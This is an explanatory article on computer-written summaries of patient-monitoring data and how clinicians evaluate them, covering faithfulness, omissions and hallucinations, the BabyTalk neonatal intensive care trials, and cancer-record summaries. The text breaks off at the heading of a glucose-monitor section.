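# Natural-language explanations of health-monitoring data for clinicians: usability and evaluation

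## What a written explanation of monitoring data is, and what can go wrong with it

Hospitals and home-care services track patients with bedside monitors, wristbands, glucose sensors and motion detectors. These devices produce far more numbers than a doctor or nurse has time to read, and for several decades researchers have built software, usually called data-to-text, that turns the numbers into sentences. Older systems use rules that programmers and clinicians wrote by hand. Newer ones pass the data to a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and writes fluent prose in response to instructions and data.

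Monitoring output is whatever an automated system reports about a patient: a reading, an alarm, a risk score or a detected change. A written explanation turns this output into a few lines for a clinician, who may respond by phoning the patient, changing a drug or taking no action.

### From sensor to sentence

An invented patient, a 70-year-old woman who lives at home, wears a smartwatch to bed. Producing a sentence about her week for her doctor takes five steps. First, the watch shines light into her skin to measure the change in blood volume at each heartbeat, and it records her movement. Second, software reduces each night's data to summary features, here her average heart rate between midnight and 7 a.m. and her time asleep. Third, a detection step compares those features with her own past values. The fourth step selects which findings to report, and the fifth puts them into words. Pauws,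 Gatt and colleagues (2018) divide the same process into slightly different stages in *Making effective use of healthcare data using data-to-text technology*.

Her usual night-time heart rate is 58 beats per minute (bpm), the median of all her nights so far, and she usually sleeps 7 hours. The system raises an alert when her nightly average is at least 4 bpm above her median two nights in a row. This rule is a simplified version of NightSignal, a smartwatch algorithm for detecting early infections that Alavi, Bogu and colleagues describe in *Real-time alerting system for COVID-19 and other stress events using wearable data* (2021).

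| Night ending | Average heart rate (bpm) | Difference from usual | Time asleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 58 | 0 | 7 h 10 min |
| Tuesday | 57 | −1 | 6 h 55 min |
| Wednesday | 59 | +1 | 7 h 05 min |
| Thursday | 58 | 0 | 7 h 00 min |
| Friday | 63 | +5 | 6 h 10 min |
| Saturday | 65 | +7 | 5 h 40 min |
| Sunday | 64 | +6 | 5 h 50 min |

The alert goes off on Saturday morning. Over the last three nights, her heart rate has averaged 64 bpm and the watch has recorded just under 6 hours of sleep.

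A good text needs good data, as Cawsey, Webber and Jones (1997) noted in *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare*. The heart-rate figures are fairly reliable. In *Validation of nocturnal resting heart rate and heart rate variability*, Dial, Hollander and colleagues (2025) compared four wearables with a chest-strap electrocardiogram in 13 healthy adults and found average errors of about 1 to 1.8 bpm, well below a rise of 6 bpm. Sleep time is less reliable. In *A performance validation of six commercial wrist-worn wearable sleep-tracking devices*, Schyvens, Peters and colleagues (2025) tested 62 adults in a sleep laboratory and found average errors in total sleep time of 28 to 61 minutes a night, depending on the device. The watches often recorded lying awake as sleep, and for one model 18 of 43 recordings were missing or incomplete. The woman's lost hour of sleep is about as large as the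 largest of these average errors, so a sentence giving her sleep to the minute would be more precise than the sensor.

Whether a rise in heart rate counts as an event depends partly on the detection rule. Quer, Gouda and colleagues (2020), in *Inter- and intraindividual variability in daily resting heart rate*, studied 92,457 adults and counted a rise as unusual only if it was more than two standard deviations above the person's recent average on at least three consecutive measurements within five days. The average standard deviation was about 3 bpm. If the woman's is the same and her recent average is 58 bpm, her heart rate has to exceed 64 bpm on all three nights. It does so only on Saturday, so she has no event under this rule, although she has one under another published rule.

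Choosing what to report also takes judgement. Gkatzia notes in *Content Selection in Data-to-Text Systems* that experts who write up the same data pick different events, so developers have no single correct summary to aim for.

### Three things called "explanation"

A doctor who sees the alert may ask for an explanation, and the word has three meanings that are easy to run together.

A written explanation of monitoring data can be a description of what changed, such as "Her night-time heart rate rose by about 6 bpm from Friday." Anyone with the data table can check that.

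It can also mean a suggestion of why it changed in the patient, which is a medical hypothesis that the watch data can hardly settle. In the study by Alavi and colleagues, NightSignal raised an alert for 67 of 84 people with COVID-19 at or before their first symptoms, or their positive test if they had no symptoms. But about one day in eight outside the infection periods also produced a red alert. Participants connected their alerts with stress, alcohol, hard exercise, travel and poor sleep, and vaccination set off alerts too. The woman's rise also runs into a weekend, and *Testing the Impact of Intensive, Longitudinal Sampling on Assessments of Statistical Power* reports higher heart rates on weekend nights, by a median of about 3 bpm in the quarter of people with the largest difference. Her doctor would have to ask her what she had been doing, and perhaps examine her.

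Finally, it can mean an account of why the system flagged the week: the average was 5 bpm above her median one night and 7 bpm above it the next, and the rule requires at least 4 on two successive nights. This account is easy to get right when the rule is hand-written. Cawsey and colleagues describe how MYCIN, an early medical expert system, turned the rule behind a conclusion into an English sentence, so the explanation could hardly differ from the reasoning.

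Many current risk scores come from models that contain no readable rule, so developers often explain them with feature attribution, which divides a prediction into contributions from each input. SHAP is a widely used method. The test of such an explanation is whether the reasons it gives are those that drove the prediction, which is called faithfulness to the model. There is more than one way to compute the contributions. Suppose heart rate and sleep usually change together and a model uses only heart rate. One way gives sleep no credit, while another gives it some because it carries information about heart rate. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on whether the user wants to understand the model or the relationships in the data.

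A reader can mistake an explanation of the model for a fact about the patient. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a doctor using a model that predicts chronic heart disease. The SHAP value for age is −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient and zero for a 53-year-old. The doctor may infer that the younger patient's predicted risk would rise with age, but this inference is safe only if the model adds up a separate effect for each input. Treating the SHAP value as evidence of a real-world cause is another mistake. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists causal claims of this type, made in published applied papers, that no standard attribution method supports without strong extra assumptions.

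Asking an LLM to explain its own answer does not solve the problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested whether the clinical concepts that models cited had driven their answers. The proportion that did so ranged from 19% for symptoms to 32% for anatomy. A model's stated reason is therefore a hypothesis about how it reached its answer, even when it sounds sensible to a physician.

### Four texts about one week

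Here is a summary of the woman's week that is accurate and readable:

> From Monday to Thursday her night-time heart rate averaged 58 bpm, which is usual for her. From Friday to Sunday it averaged 64 bpm, and the watch recorded just under 6 hours of sleep a night instead of her usual 7. The cause is unknown.

This explanation is legible, meaning that its intended reader can take it in easily. It is also faithful to the data, because the recorded data support everything in it. A developer can ensure faithfulness by grounding the explanation, which means tying each statement to data the system was given. Here, the 58 and the 64 can both be traced to rows of the table.

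The next version is just as faithful:

> HR 00–07: 58/57/59/58/63/65/64; dM: 0/−1/+1/0/+5/+7/+6; TST (min): 430/415/425/420/370/340/350; rule M+4, 2 consecutive: TRUE d6, d7.

An engineer could work with that text, but a doctor between two appointments probably could not, and might miss the rise. Making such text readable used to be a large part of the work in data-to-text, but LLMs have made it easy. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, a short history of how researchers test computer-written text, observes that LLM output is almost always fluent, so measuring readability is now less useful. Fluency also makes false statements riskier, because readers are more likely to take them seriously when they are well written, as van Deemter argues in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024).

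Now a fluent text with something missing:

> Over the past week her night-time heart rate averaged 61 bpm, well within the normal range for women. She slept about six and a half hours a night, and the watch recorded data on all seven nights.

Every clause is true. The weekly average is 61, and 95% of the women in the cohort of Quer and colleagues had averages between 53 and 82. But the average doesn't show the three-night rise, so a doctor would reasonably conclude that nothing happened. This error is an omission, meaning that the text leaves out an important event in the data. Van Deemter gives the example of a weather forecast that doesn't mention a hurricane, which leads listeners to infer that there won't be one.

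A text *T* is faithful to a record *R* if everything in *T* follows from *R*. Van Deemter shows that when a system's job is to express all of its input, *T* can be called complete if everything in *R* follows from *T*. A summary fails that test by design, because it should keep only the most important content. Omission from a summary can therefore be defined only against a list of important events, which somebody has to draw up first. *T* contains an omission if an event on the list does not follow from it.

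The last text is also fluent, and it reports the rise:

> A developing chest infection has raised her night-time heart rate from 58 to 64 bpm since Friday. She has also had a temperature of 38.1 °C and is sleeping about an hour less than usual.

The watch recorded no temperature, so the temperature in the explanation is an unsupported statement, a claim with no basis in the data. Most of the literature calls this a hallucination. The chest infection is an overreach, an interpretation stronger than the data justify. It would still be an overreach if an X-ray confirmed pneumonia on Tuesday, because the data available on Sunday did not justify that conclusion. Anyone with the record can spot the unsupported temperature, but recognizing the overreach requires some knowledge of what else raises a heart rate at night.

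It can be hard to tell when an inference goes beyond what the data support. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, raises the case of statements that are likely but not guaranteed to be true. A reader commented on the post that changing "type 1 diabetes" to "insulin-dependent" is harmless, but changing "type 2 diabetes" the same way adds information that may not be in the record.

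Errors also differ in how much they matter. Reiter points out that in a consultation summary, falsely reporting that the patient was vomiting is serious, while falsely reporting that the patient's wife was vomiting probably is not. A system that makes more errors can therefore be safer. For the woman with the watch, writing 59 instead of 58 would matter much less than omitting the weekend.

### Ways of testing the texts

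The cheapest tests are automatic text scores. Older ones, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words or phrases that a generated text shares with a reference text written by a person. Suppose a nurse has written "Her night-time heart rate rose from 58 to 64 bpm". The sentence "Her night-time heart rate fell from 64 to 58 bpm" shares nine of its ten words with the nurse's but wrongly reports a fall. "Pulse during sleep climbed by six beats a minute" is correct but shares none. Reiter adds that the comparison stops making sense once the software may write better than the person. Many researchers now use an LLM judge, a language model that scores the text in place of a human rater and can recognise a paraphrase. Reiter finds that LLM judges work well in some cases and badly in others, and that many researchers never check whether theirs works well.

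Checks against known events compare the text with the record itself, and they can run in two directions. An evaluator can split the text into single claims and look for each one in the data, a method that *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) borrows from work on long factual texts. This would catch the invented temperature. The evaluator can also start from a list of events and look for each one in the text, which would catch the missing rise. *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (2026) focuses on this kind of event-level check. The results depend on which events are listed. For example, the bland weekly average contains an omission under the NightSignal rule but not under the stricter rule of Quer and colleagues. A match also doesn't show that a doctor would have wanted to know about the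 event.

In expert assessment, clinicians rate the texts, mark errors or compare the texts with the data. They can recognise overreach and tell a dangerous error from a harmless one, but how much they find depends on what they are shown. A physician who sees only the chest-infection text cannot know that the temperature is invented. In *Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models* (2026), physicians and medical students could see the wearable data when they rated sleep advice, and they answered a separate question on whether statements about the data matched it. On 16 general questions, the two physicians gave the study's own small model an average of 4.64 and a rival, GPT Health, 4.41. On data accuracy the averages were 4.80 and 3.80, a much larger gap than on the general questions. Two physicians are very few, though, and such a study also needs to report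 inter-rater agreement, the extent to which independent judges give the same verdict on the same text.

A decision test measures what clinicians would do after reading an explanation, which a good rating doesn't show. For example, one could give half of a group of doctors the accurate summary of the woman's week and the other half the bland one, then count how many in each half would phone her. The same design can reveal automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should overrule it. The test's weakness is that the doctors have time, nobody interrupts them, and somebody had to decide the right answer beforehand. Results can also change a good deal with real users. Reiter cites an experiment with the general public in which LLMs handled health queries well when given the scenario directly or tested with a simulated user, but much worse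 with real people.

Researchers can test the texts under real conditions, including interruptions and nights of missing data, by studying their use on a ward or in a home-monitoring service. Such a study can show whether staff open the texts and what they do next. It needs a comparison group, ideally in a randomised trial, to show that patients do better because of the texts. Pauws and colleagues describe one of the few such trials, of a system called STOP that wrote smoking-cessation letters from each smoker's answers to a questionnaire. The tailored letters worked no better than untailored ones.

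Even a trial can miss a rare and serious error. Reiter considers a medical LLM unacceptable if 0.1% of its output is harmful. At that rate, a test of 30 texts has a 97% chance of including no harmful ones, and a test would need about 3,000 texts to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Few studies with clinicians use close to that many, so Reiter expects safety testing to continue after a system is in use.

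## Newborn intensive care: computer-written summaries tested against graphs

A neonatal intensive care unit (NICU) treats babies who are very premature or seriously ill. Sensors on each baby measure heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen, carbon dioxide and temperature, as often as once a second. A screen by the cot shows the measurements as trend graphs. These are hard to read because a sensor that slips or falls off moves the line just as a change in the baby does, and staff have to tell these false readings, called artefacts, from real ones. In the 2000s, researchers in Edinburgh and Aberdeen studied whether a few paragraphs of text would help staff more than the graphs did. They first studied text written by clinicians, then text generated by software.

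### Expert-written text against graphs

Law and colleagues published the first of these experiments in 2005. They recruited 40 NICU staff, eight from each of five groups: junior, intermediate and senior nurses, and junior and senior doctors. Each participant worked through a series of scenarios on a computer. A scenario contained about 40 minutes of data from a real baby, and the participant chose what to do next from a list of 18 actions, including doing nothing. Half of the scenarios appeared as trend graphs and half as text. Two experts wrote the texts, which described the measurements and any treatment but did not interpret them medically.

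Participants chose more of the appropriate actions when they read text than when they saw graphs. They took about as long with either format, and the staff groups did not differ significantly. Law and colleagues counted only the appropriate actions, so ticking extra boxes did not lower a participant's score. Van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues (2008) later rescored the same answers in *When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words*, this time with a penalty for inappropriate actions, and participants still scored significantly higher with text.

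Most participants nevertheless said they preferred the graphs, perhaps because the graphs resembled the ones they saw at work. A hospital that had only asked staff for their opinion would therefore have kept the graphs, without learning that staff did better with the text.

*The Importance of Narrative and Other Lessons from an Evaluation* (Reiter, Gatt and colleagues, 2008) reports that some of the summaries took several hours to write. No ward can spend that long describing 40 minutes of data, so the BabyTalk project, a collaboration between the Edinburgh and Aberdeen groups, set out to have software write the summaries instead.

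### From a morphine injection to three sentences

BT-45, the project's first system, summarises about 45 minutes of data. *Automatic generation of textual summaries from neonatal intensive care data* (2009) describes it as combining signal processing, medical reasoning and language generation. BT-45 uses rules written by programmers, many based on what clinical experts told them, and contains no language model, so a reader can trace how it produces each word. Pauws and colleagues trace an example that covers only three minutes.

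The input is five sensor channels and a note that staff gave the baby morphine at 10:39. BT-45 first cuts each channel into segments and looks for shapes such as spikes, steps and flat stretches. It then labels them using an ontology, a structured vocabulary of things that happen in a NICU. A sharp downward spike in heart rate, for example, becomes a bradycardia, the medical term for a slow heartbeat. This stage produces six events:

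| Source | Event | In the final text? |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Bradycardia just before 10:40 | Yes |
| Oxygen saturation | Downward step just before 10:40 | Yes |
| Mean blood pressure | Upward spike at about 10:40 | Yes |
| Core temperature | Stable at 37.5 °C | No |
| Toe temperature | Stable at 36 °C | No |
| Staff record | Morphine at 10:39 | Yes |

Next, rules give every event an importance score. Some events always get the maximum and always appear in the text. Other events' scores depend on what else has happened, so a bradycardia can score higher if it follows a dose of morphine. The two stable temperatures score low because they are less useful to a clinician deciding what to do, and BT-45 leaves them out.

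The scoring rules are in effect a list of important events, and leaving out the temperatures is consistent with that list. But readers who don't know the rules can't tell from the finished text whether the temperatures were steady or the temperature sensors were off.

BT-45 then puts the four remaining events in order. It builds a network of events, with links labelled, for example, "caused", "came before" or "belongs to the same bodily system". The morphine goes first because being given medication can stress a baby and change its heart rate, so it may have caused the other events. Another rule joins the bradycardia and the rise in blood pressure in one sentence, because both concern the heart and circulation. The fall in oxygen saturation has its own sentence.

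BT-45 then selects the words. It could have given the measured length of the bradycardia in seconds, but its rules produce "momentary" because the developers had studied how doctors describe such episodes. A vague word like this is safe only if it always means the same thing. Pauws and colleagues mention a study in which engineers preferred computer-written weather forecasts to those by meteorologists, partly because expressions such as "early evening" had a more consistent meaning in the computer-written ones.

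In the last step, a software library called SimpleNLG handles word endings, agreement and punctuation, while BT-45's own rules choose the sentence pattern. These rules always put drug treatment in the passive, so the 23-word text opens with "An injection of morphine was given at 10.39." The second sentence reports a "momentary bradycardia" and a rise in mean blood pressure to 40, and the third reports a fall in oxygen saturation to 79.

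The data support each of those statements, and none of them attributes anything to the morphine. But BT-45 put the injection first because of a possible causal link, and a reader who sees an injection followed by a slow heartbeat is likely to connect the two. An evaluator who checked each statement against the record would find no error, because only the order of the sentences suggests the link.

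Elsewhere BT-45's summaries included such links explicitly. Reiter and colleagues print one about another baby, whose oxygen saturation fell to 65% at 13:50. In the summary, the oxygen in the baby's air supply was set to 50% "as a result". The clinicians who described the same episode joined the two events with "and". The causal link is medically sensible and probably right, but BT-45 used a rule to add "as a result", and the record shows only that the second event came about a minute after the first.

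### The decision test of BT-45

Van der Meulen and colleagues tested BT-45 with 18 doctors and 17 nurses from the NICU at the Royal Infirmary of Edinburgh. About half of the 35 had worked in the specialty for a year or less, and the rest for at least eight years. The study used 24 new scenarios. Twenty-one led up to an action that ward staff had taken for the baby, such as clearing its airway by suction, supporting its blood pressure or checking the monitoring equipment. There were seven of these target actions, with three scenarios for each. In the other three scenarios, staff had taken no action and none had been needed.

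Each scenario came in three formats. For the human text, a consultant neonatologist and two experienced nurses wrote separate summaries and then agreed on one. A computer scientist reviewed it and recommended changes wherever it seemed to interpret the data medically. BT-45 generated the computer text from the sensor data and the recorded events. The third format was a screen of trend graphs with clickable markers that gave details of events, but only events mentioned in the human text had markers.

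Every participant saw eight scenarios in each format, in three sessions on the computer, and nobody saw the same scenario twice. The researchers varied which scenarios went with which format, so that easy scenarios would not favour one format. A participant had three minutes to tick any number of the 18 actions. Nobody told the participants that a computer had written some of the texts, and none seemed to realise it, though several found some of the computer's descriptions "awkward" or "inconsistent".

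The three clinicians who wrote the human texts also decided beforehand which actions were appropriate, which were inappropriate because they could do harm, and which were unnecessary but harmless. The score for a scenario was

score = (share of the appropriate actions ticked) − (share of the inappropriate actions ticked).

Suppose 2 actions are appropriate and 13 are inappropriate. Someone who ticks one appropriate action and two inappropriate ones scores 1/2 − 2/13, or 0.35. A perfect answer scores 1, and ticking every box scores 0.

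| Format | Average score | Average time to first appropriate action |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 0.39 | 77 seconds |
| BT-45 text | 0.34 | 79 seconds |
| Graphs | 0.33 | 73 seconds |

The differences in time were not significant. The human text had the highest average score, but the difference among the three formats fell just short of significance at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.060). In pairwise comparisons, the human text did significantly better than both the graphs and the BT-45 text. An analysis by scenario instead of by participant gave the same ranking and a much clearer result (p < 0.005). The advantage of human text over graphs is fairly secure, since Law and colleagues had also found it. However, six of the senior doctors and six of the senior nurses had taken part in both experiments, so the two groups of participants were not fully independent.

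The near-tie between BT-45 and the graphs is less clear. Van der Meulen and colleagues conclude that the computer text was at least as good as the graphs, but a non-significant difference does not prove that two formats are equal. The human text's lead of 0.06 over the graphs was barely significant, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of 0.04 between the BT-45 text and the graphs, in either direction. However, the near-tie is more impressive because the participants used graphs every day and had never worked with texts like these.

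Scores also varied between staff groups. Junior nurses had the most to gain from good text, averaging 0.43 with human text, 0.31 with graphs and 0.28 with BT-45. Junior doctors did slightly better with BT-45 (0.35) than with human text (0.33). Each average covers only eight or nine people, and the overall test found no significant evidence that the best format depended on the group, so these differences at most justify a larger study.

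The design may have favoured the human text because its writers also drew up the answer key. They kept medical interpretation out of their sentences, but they still had to choose what to mention, and people tend to mention what they think matters. If they thought a falling temperature was important in a scenario, they were likely both to describe it clearly and to mark "manage temperature" as appropriate. BT-45's developers had access to the larger collection of data from which the scenarios came, but did not know which cases the test would use. An answer key from a separate panel of clinicians would have removed this possible advantage.

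Van der Meulen and colleagues also tried two other measures. Participants again did best with human-written text on the share of appropriate actions they found, but the share of their ticked actions that were appropriate did not differ significantly between formats. Good text seems to have helped staff think of more of the right actions without making them noticeably better at avoiding wrong ones.

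### Why the computer text did worse than the human text

After the experiment, Reiter and colleagues, who had built BT-45, examined its texts to find out what had gone wrong. They first split the scores by target action. Each average covers about 35 answers from only three scenarios.

| Target action | Human text | BT-45 text |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust monitoring equipment | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Manage temperature | 0.55 | 0.33 |
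| No action | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Adjust breathing support (CPAP) | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Adjust ventilation | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Remove breathing tube | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Suction | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Support blood pressure | 0.45 | 0.55 |

BT-45 did about as well as the clinicians, or a little better, on five of the eight target actions. Its entire shortfall came from the other three, which are in the top three rows.

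The largest gap was in scenarios where a sensor needed attention. BT-45's rules give artefacts a low importance score, which is sensible when the baby needs treatment but not when someone needs to fix the sensor. In one of these scenarios, the oxygen and carbon dioxide readings were full of implausible values. The clinicians' text described spikes in both and mentioned "several episodes of artefact". BT-45's text mentioned one oxygen spike and no artefacts. The software had classified at least some of the false readings as artefacts and left them out for that reason.

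A better score for artefacts would not easily fix this, because their importance depends on what is wrong. Reiter and colleagues consider having BT-45 make an overall diagnosis first and then write about either the baby or the equipment, but they are unsure whether that is feasible or even desirable. BT-45 would then be interpreting data rather than describing them, and a wrong diagnosis would affect the whole summary.

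BT-45 did badly in the temperature scenarios for a different reason. A NICU measures a baby's temperature at the core and at the toe, and staff want to know how the two compare, but BT-45 described each sensor separately. In one scenario, it gave the core temperature as 36.4 °C in its opening list of readings and mentioned a fall in the toe temperature in a later paragraph. The clinicians reported nearly the same facts, but they wrote "He is warm centrally" and noted the falling toe temperature in the same sentence. Across all 24 scenarios, BT-45 wrote 18 paragraphs that mentioned one temperature without the other, while the clinicians wrote only 3.

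When the right response was to do nothing, the reader needed to know that the baby had been stable throughout. BT-45 was built to find events, so it had little to report when there were none. The rule that drops steady temperatures from the morphine example works well for an eventful three minutes, but a summary of a quiet 45 minutes should mainly report that the readings were steady.

Some sentences in BT-45's summaries were individually true but made no sense together. In the scenario with the faulty sensors, BT-45 wrote that the oxygen reading "suddenly decreased to 8.1" and, two sentences later, that it "suddenly decreased to 9.3". Participants complained that a value cannot fall from 8.1 to 9.3. The reading had jumped to 19 in between, but BT-45 had correctly left that out as an artefact. Reiter and colleagues call this a problem of continuity, as in film-making. An evaluator who checked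 each number against the record would find no error in either sentence. The clinicians' own text had a similar slip, with the toe temperature falling to 35.4 °C and later "falling" to 35.7 °C, but nobody complained about it.

BT-45 could also attach a correct time to the wrong event. In the same scenario, staff tried three times to insert a line into a vein, at 13:53, 13:58 and 14:08, and failed each time. BT-45 grouped the attempts into one event and dated it by its start, so it reported three failed attempts at 13:53. That is tolerable, but if the third attempt had worked, the same rule would have produced "After three attempts, at 13.53 a peripheral venous line was inserted successfully." A reader would then place the success 15 minutes too early, which could matter when working out the effect of a drug given through the line.

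Reiter and colleagues trace most of these faults to weak narrative. Andy McKinlay and Chris McVittie, two specialists in analysing conversation and text, compared some of the texts for them and found that the clinicians were much better than BT-45 at linking related events into a coherent whole. BT-45's texts also had no conclusion. Doctors and nurses on the project had said informally that they valued stories about the babies, and that the written notes they had used years earlier conveyed stories in a way that graphs did not.

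The diagnosis is plausible, but it was made afterwards, from reading the texts. Nobody tested it by giving staff the same facts as a story and as a list and comparing their decisions. The human texts also tended to be longer than BT-45's and contained different events. Reiter and colleagues measured the overlap in events between each pair of texts on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical content), and the average was only 0.21. The choice of facts may therefore explain part of the gap.

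BT-45 texts that shared more events with the human text also did not produce results significantly closer to it in the decision test. A developer who scored BT-45 by how closely its content matched what clinicians chose to include would therefore have learned little about which summaries helped staff.

### BT-Nurse: two months on a working ward

The project's next system for staff, BT-Nurse, covered a whole 12-hour nursing shift. In *BT-Nurse*, Hunter, Freer and colleagues describe a two-month trial of the system in the Edinburgh NICU. Such a summary suits a handover between shifts, because the departing nurse may forget something and the arriving nurse may not take everything in.

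BT-Nurse worked much as BT-45 did, but with messier data. It drew everything from the unit's electronic record, where nurses enter drugs, fluids, equipment settings and hourly observations, partly as free text. It first used keywords and simple grammar to translate these entries into standard events. It also filled gaps, for example by estimating when a baby received a breathing tube from the hourly ventilation records if nobody had entered the time. Further rules inferred causes and unrecorded conditions, such as too much acid in the blood because of poor breathing. The system covered the baby's current status and problems, but only two of the ten bodily systems in a full shift summary, breathing and circulation.

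Towards the end of selected shifts, BT-Nurse produced a summary in under a minute and displayed it beside the cot. The nurse caring for the baby read it and said whether she agreed that it was understandable, accurate and helpful. Outgoing nurses judged whether it would help them write their end-of-shift summary, and incoming nurses judged whether it would help them plan care. In total, 54 of the unit's 93 nurses gave 165 assessments of 148 summaries, which described 31 babies.

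| Nurses' view of the summary | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 90.3% | 7.9% | 1.8% |
| Accurate | 70.3% | 24.2% | 5.5% |
| Helpful | 58.8% | 33.3% | 7.9% |

The percentages are shares of the 165 assessments, so a nurse who took part several times is counted each time. The percentages fall from top to bottom. A nurse could find a summary clear without finding it correct or useful.

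The nurses' written comments are more informative about the errors than the ratings are. Hunter and colleagues divided the comments into 237 points, and three of the researchers sorted these independently, with moderate to good agreement. The largest group, 109 points, concerned missing content. Many of these were about topics that BT-Nurse was never meant to cover, such as nutrition. Even without those, nurses asked for more content much more often than for less. One nurse wanted a very small baby's summary to mention that the breathing tube was size 2.0. BT-Nurse never reported tube size because it seldom matters, but it did matter for this baby. BT-45's trouble with faulty sensors also came from applying a generally sound rule about importance to a case where it failed.

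Another 46 points concerned incorrect content. Some errors were already in the patient record, but most came from faults in the software. BT-Nurse sometimes listed problems as current after staff had dealt with them, because it misread a table in the database. An error like this produces a fluent, specific sentence about a problem the baby once had, so a reader who did not know the baby would have little reason to doubt it.

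Those 46 points are more than the accuracy ratings would suggest. Nurses disagreed that the summary was accurate in only nine assessments (5.5%). Unless those nine contained about five errors each, some nurses must have spotted a mistake and still chosen "neutral" or "agree". That is reasonable when a summary is mostly right, but it means that "70% accurate" is not the share of summaries without errors. The true share could well be lower, since nobody checked every summary line by line against the record, and nurses can miss things. One nurse wrote, "BT picked up the change in HR trend that I had not noticed".

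Only 11 comments were about language, all negative and mostly about personal taste. Eight others were about the story as a whole, for instance that the summary did not connect an observation with the treatment that followed it. Reiter and colleagues had earlier found the same weakness in BT-45.

A summary with a wrong problem list could harm a baby if a nurse acted on it. Several features of the trial made such harm unlikely. The outgoing nurse had just spent a shift with the baby and could recognise a false statement. The incoming nurse received the usual spoken handover and could look at the computerised charts, so the summary only supplemented her normal sources. No nurse had to use it for anything beyond the assessment. *Automatic generation of natural language nursing shift summaries in neonatal intensive care* (Hunter, Freer and colleagues, 2012), a longer account of the same trial,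 adds that the evaluation was supervised.

All these safeguards depended on people who had another way of knowing the facts. They would be weaker when a nurse is short of time and reads the text instead of the charts, which is also when a summary is most tempting. Hunter and colleagues therefore called BT-Nurse a proof of concept. They wanted its reports to be about as accurate as the patient record before anyone ran a clinical trial with it. Later work in neonatal units uses LLMs. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, for example, evaluates discharge summaries against criteria that clinicians defined.

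### What the decision test and the ward ratings each established

The BT-45 experiment had an answer key and compared the computer text with other formats, so it could show that the computer text led to worse choices than human text about the same babies, and roughly in which situations. The ward trial of BT-Nurse could not show this from nurses' opinions, because a nurse who calls a summary helpful can't know what a better one would have led her to notice. The trial also had no human text for comparison, since the unit's nurses did not write detailed shift reports.

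In the 2005 experiment, staff did better with one format but preferred the other, which is a reason not to treat helpfulness ratings as a measure of decisions. Despite its 59% helpfulness rating, BT-Nurse may have improved care planning more than nurses realised, or they may have liked it even though it had no effect.

The ward trial showed that the software could run on previously unseen live records, with their gaps and mistakes, and produce text that most nurses could understand and many found useful. It also exposed faults that a test on selected scenarios was unlikely to find. One was the misread database table, an error that arises in the connection between the record system and the text generator, which a laboratory study with prepared data may never use. The BT-45 participants sat in a quiet room with 45 minutes of selected data and could not see the baby. They also had either text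 or graphs, whereas a ward would almost certainly provide both, and the experiment did not test the combination.

Neither study was large enough to rule out rare, dangerous errors. Reiter considers a 0.1% rate of harmful summaries unacceptable, but if BT-Nurse had produced them at that rate, a trial of 148 summaries would have had only about a 14% chance of containing at least one.

### Summaries of cancer patients' histories

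Around the same time, another British group tested generated text about much longer periods and measured how quickly clinicians could find facts in it. In *Data-to-text summarisation of patient records*, Scott, Hallett and Fettiplace (2013) asked 21 clinicians, nine of them final-year medical students, to prepare for a first consultation with two cancer patients. Each clinician received the original hospital file for one patient and three computer-written summaries for the other. One patient's file ran to 54 pages, while two of her summaries took up two pages each. After five minutes of reading, the clinicians answered ten questions, such as when chemotherapy had started and where the cancer had returned, and they could keep consulting the documents. They got an average of 8.04 answers right with the summaries and 7.56 with the files, not a significant difference, but they needed 6.07 minutes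 instead of 11.90. Here the clinicians' opinions matched their performance, since 18 of the 19 who filled in a questionnaire rated the summaries 4 or 5 out of 5 for helpfulness. The study is strong evidence that the summaries save time but weaker evidence that they are safe. It covered only two patients, and clinical advisers had chosen the ten questions as the key ones, so a summary could leave out anything else without lowering the score. One clinician noticed that the text did not make clear whether the patient's anaemia was causing symptoms. Asked how they would use the summaries, 14 of the 19 said they would find information there and then double-check it in the full record. That habit would catch a wrong date but not an event missing from the summary, because the clinician would not know to look for it.

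## Glucose-monitor summaries: what clinicians' ratings can establish

Diabetes is a good field for examining clinicians' ratings because part of every glucose summary can be checked by calculation. A continuous glucose monitor (CGM) is a small wearable sensor whose tip sits under the skin. Every 5 to 15 minutes it measures glucose in the fluid between cells and sends the reading to a phone or receiver. At one reading every five minutes, two weeks produce 4,032 readings. Software condenses them into a standard report, the ambulatory glucose profile (AGP), which lists a few measures and overlays all the days on one 24-hour chart. A clinician still has to work out what the report means for the patient, and several research groups have tried using LLMs to do this.

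### The measures a summary must get right

| Measure | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Time in range | Share of readings from 70 to 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L) |
| Time below range | Share under 70 mg/dL, with a separate figure for readings under 54 |
| Time above range | Share over 180 mg/dL, with a separate figure for readings over 250 |
| Coefficient of variation | Standard deviation divided by mean glucose |
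| Glucose management indicator (GMI) | 3.31 + 0.02392 × mean glucose in mg/dL, as a percentage |
| Data captured | Share of the expected readings that the sensor delivered |

Time above 180 mg/dL includes time above 250 mg/dL, so the times below, in and above range add up to 100%. The GMI expresses mean glucose on the scale of HbA1c, a laboratory test of glucose control over roughly three months. A mean of 154 mg/dL gives a GMI of 7.0%.

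A summary can give correct percentages and still leave out an important event. Suppose a sleeping patient's glucose falls below 70 mg/dL for half an hour on two nights. Those lows take up 12 of the 4,032 readings, or 0.3%, so a report that rounds to whole numbers will give the time below range as 0%. Diabetes clinicians give priority to low glucose (hypoglycaemia) at night, so a good summary has to report each of these lows and when it happened.

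### Ten simulated patients and two graders

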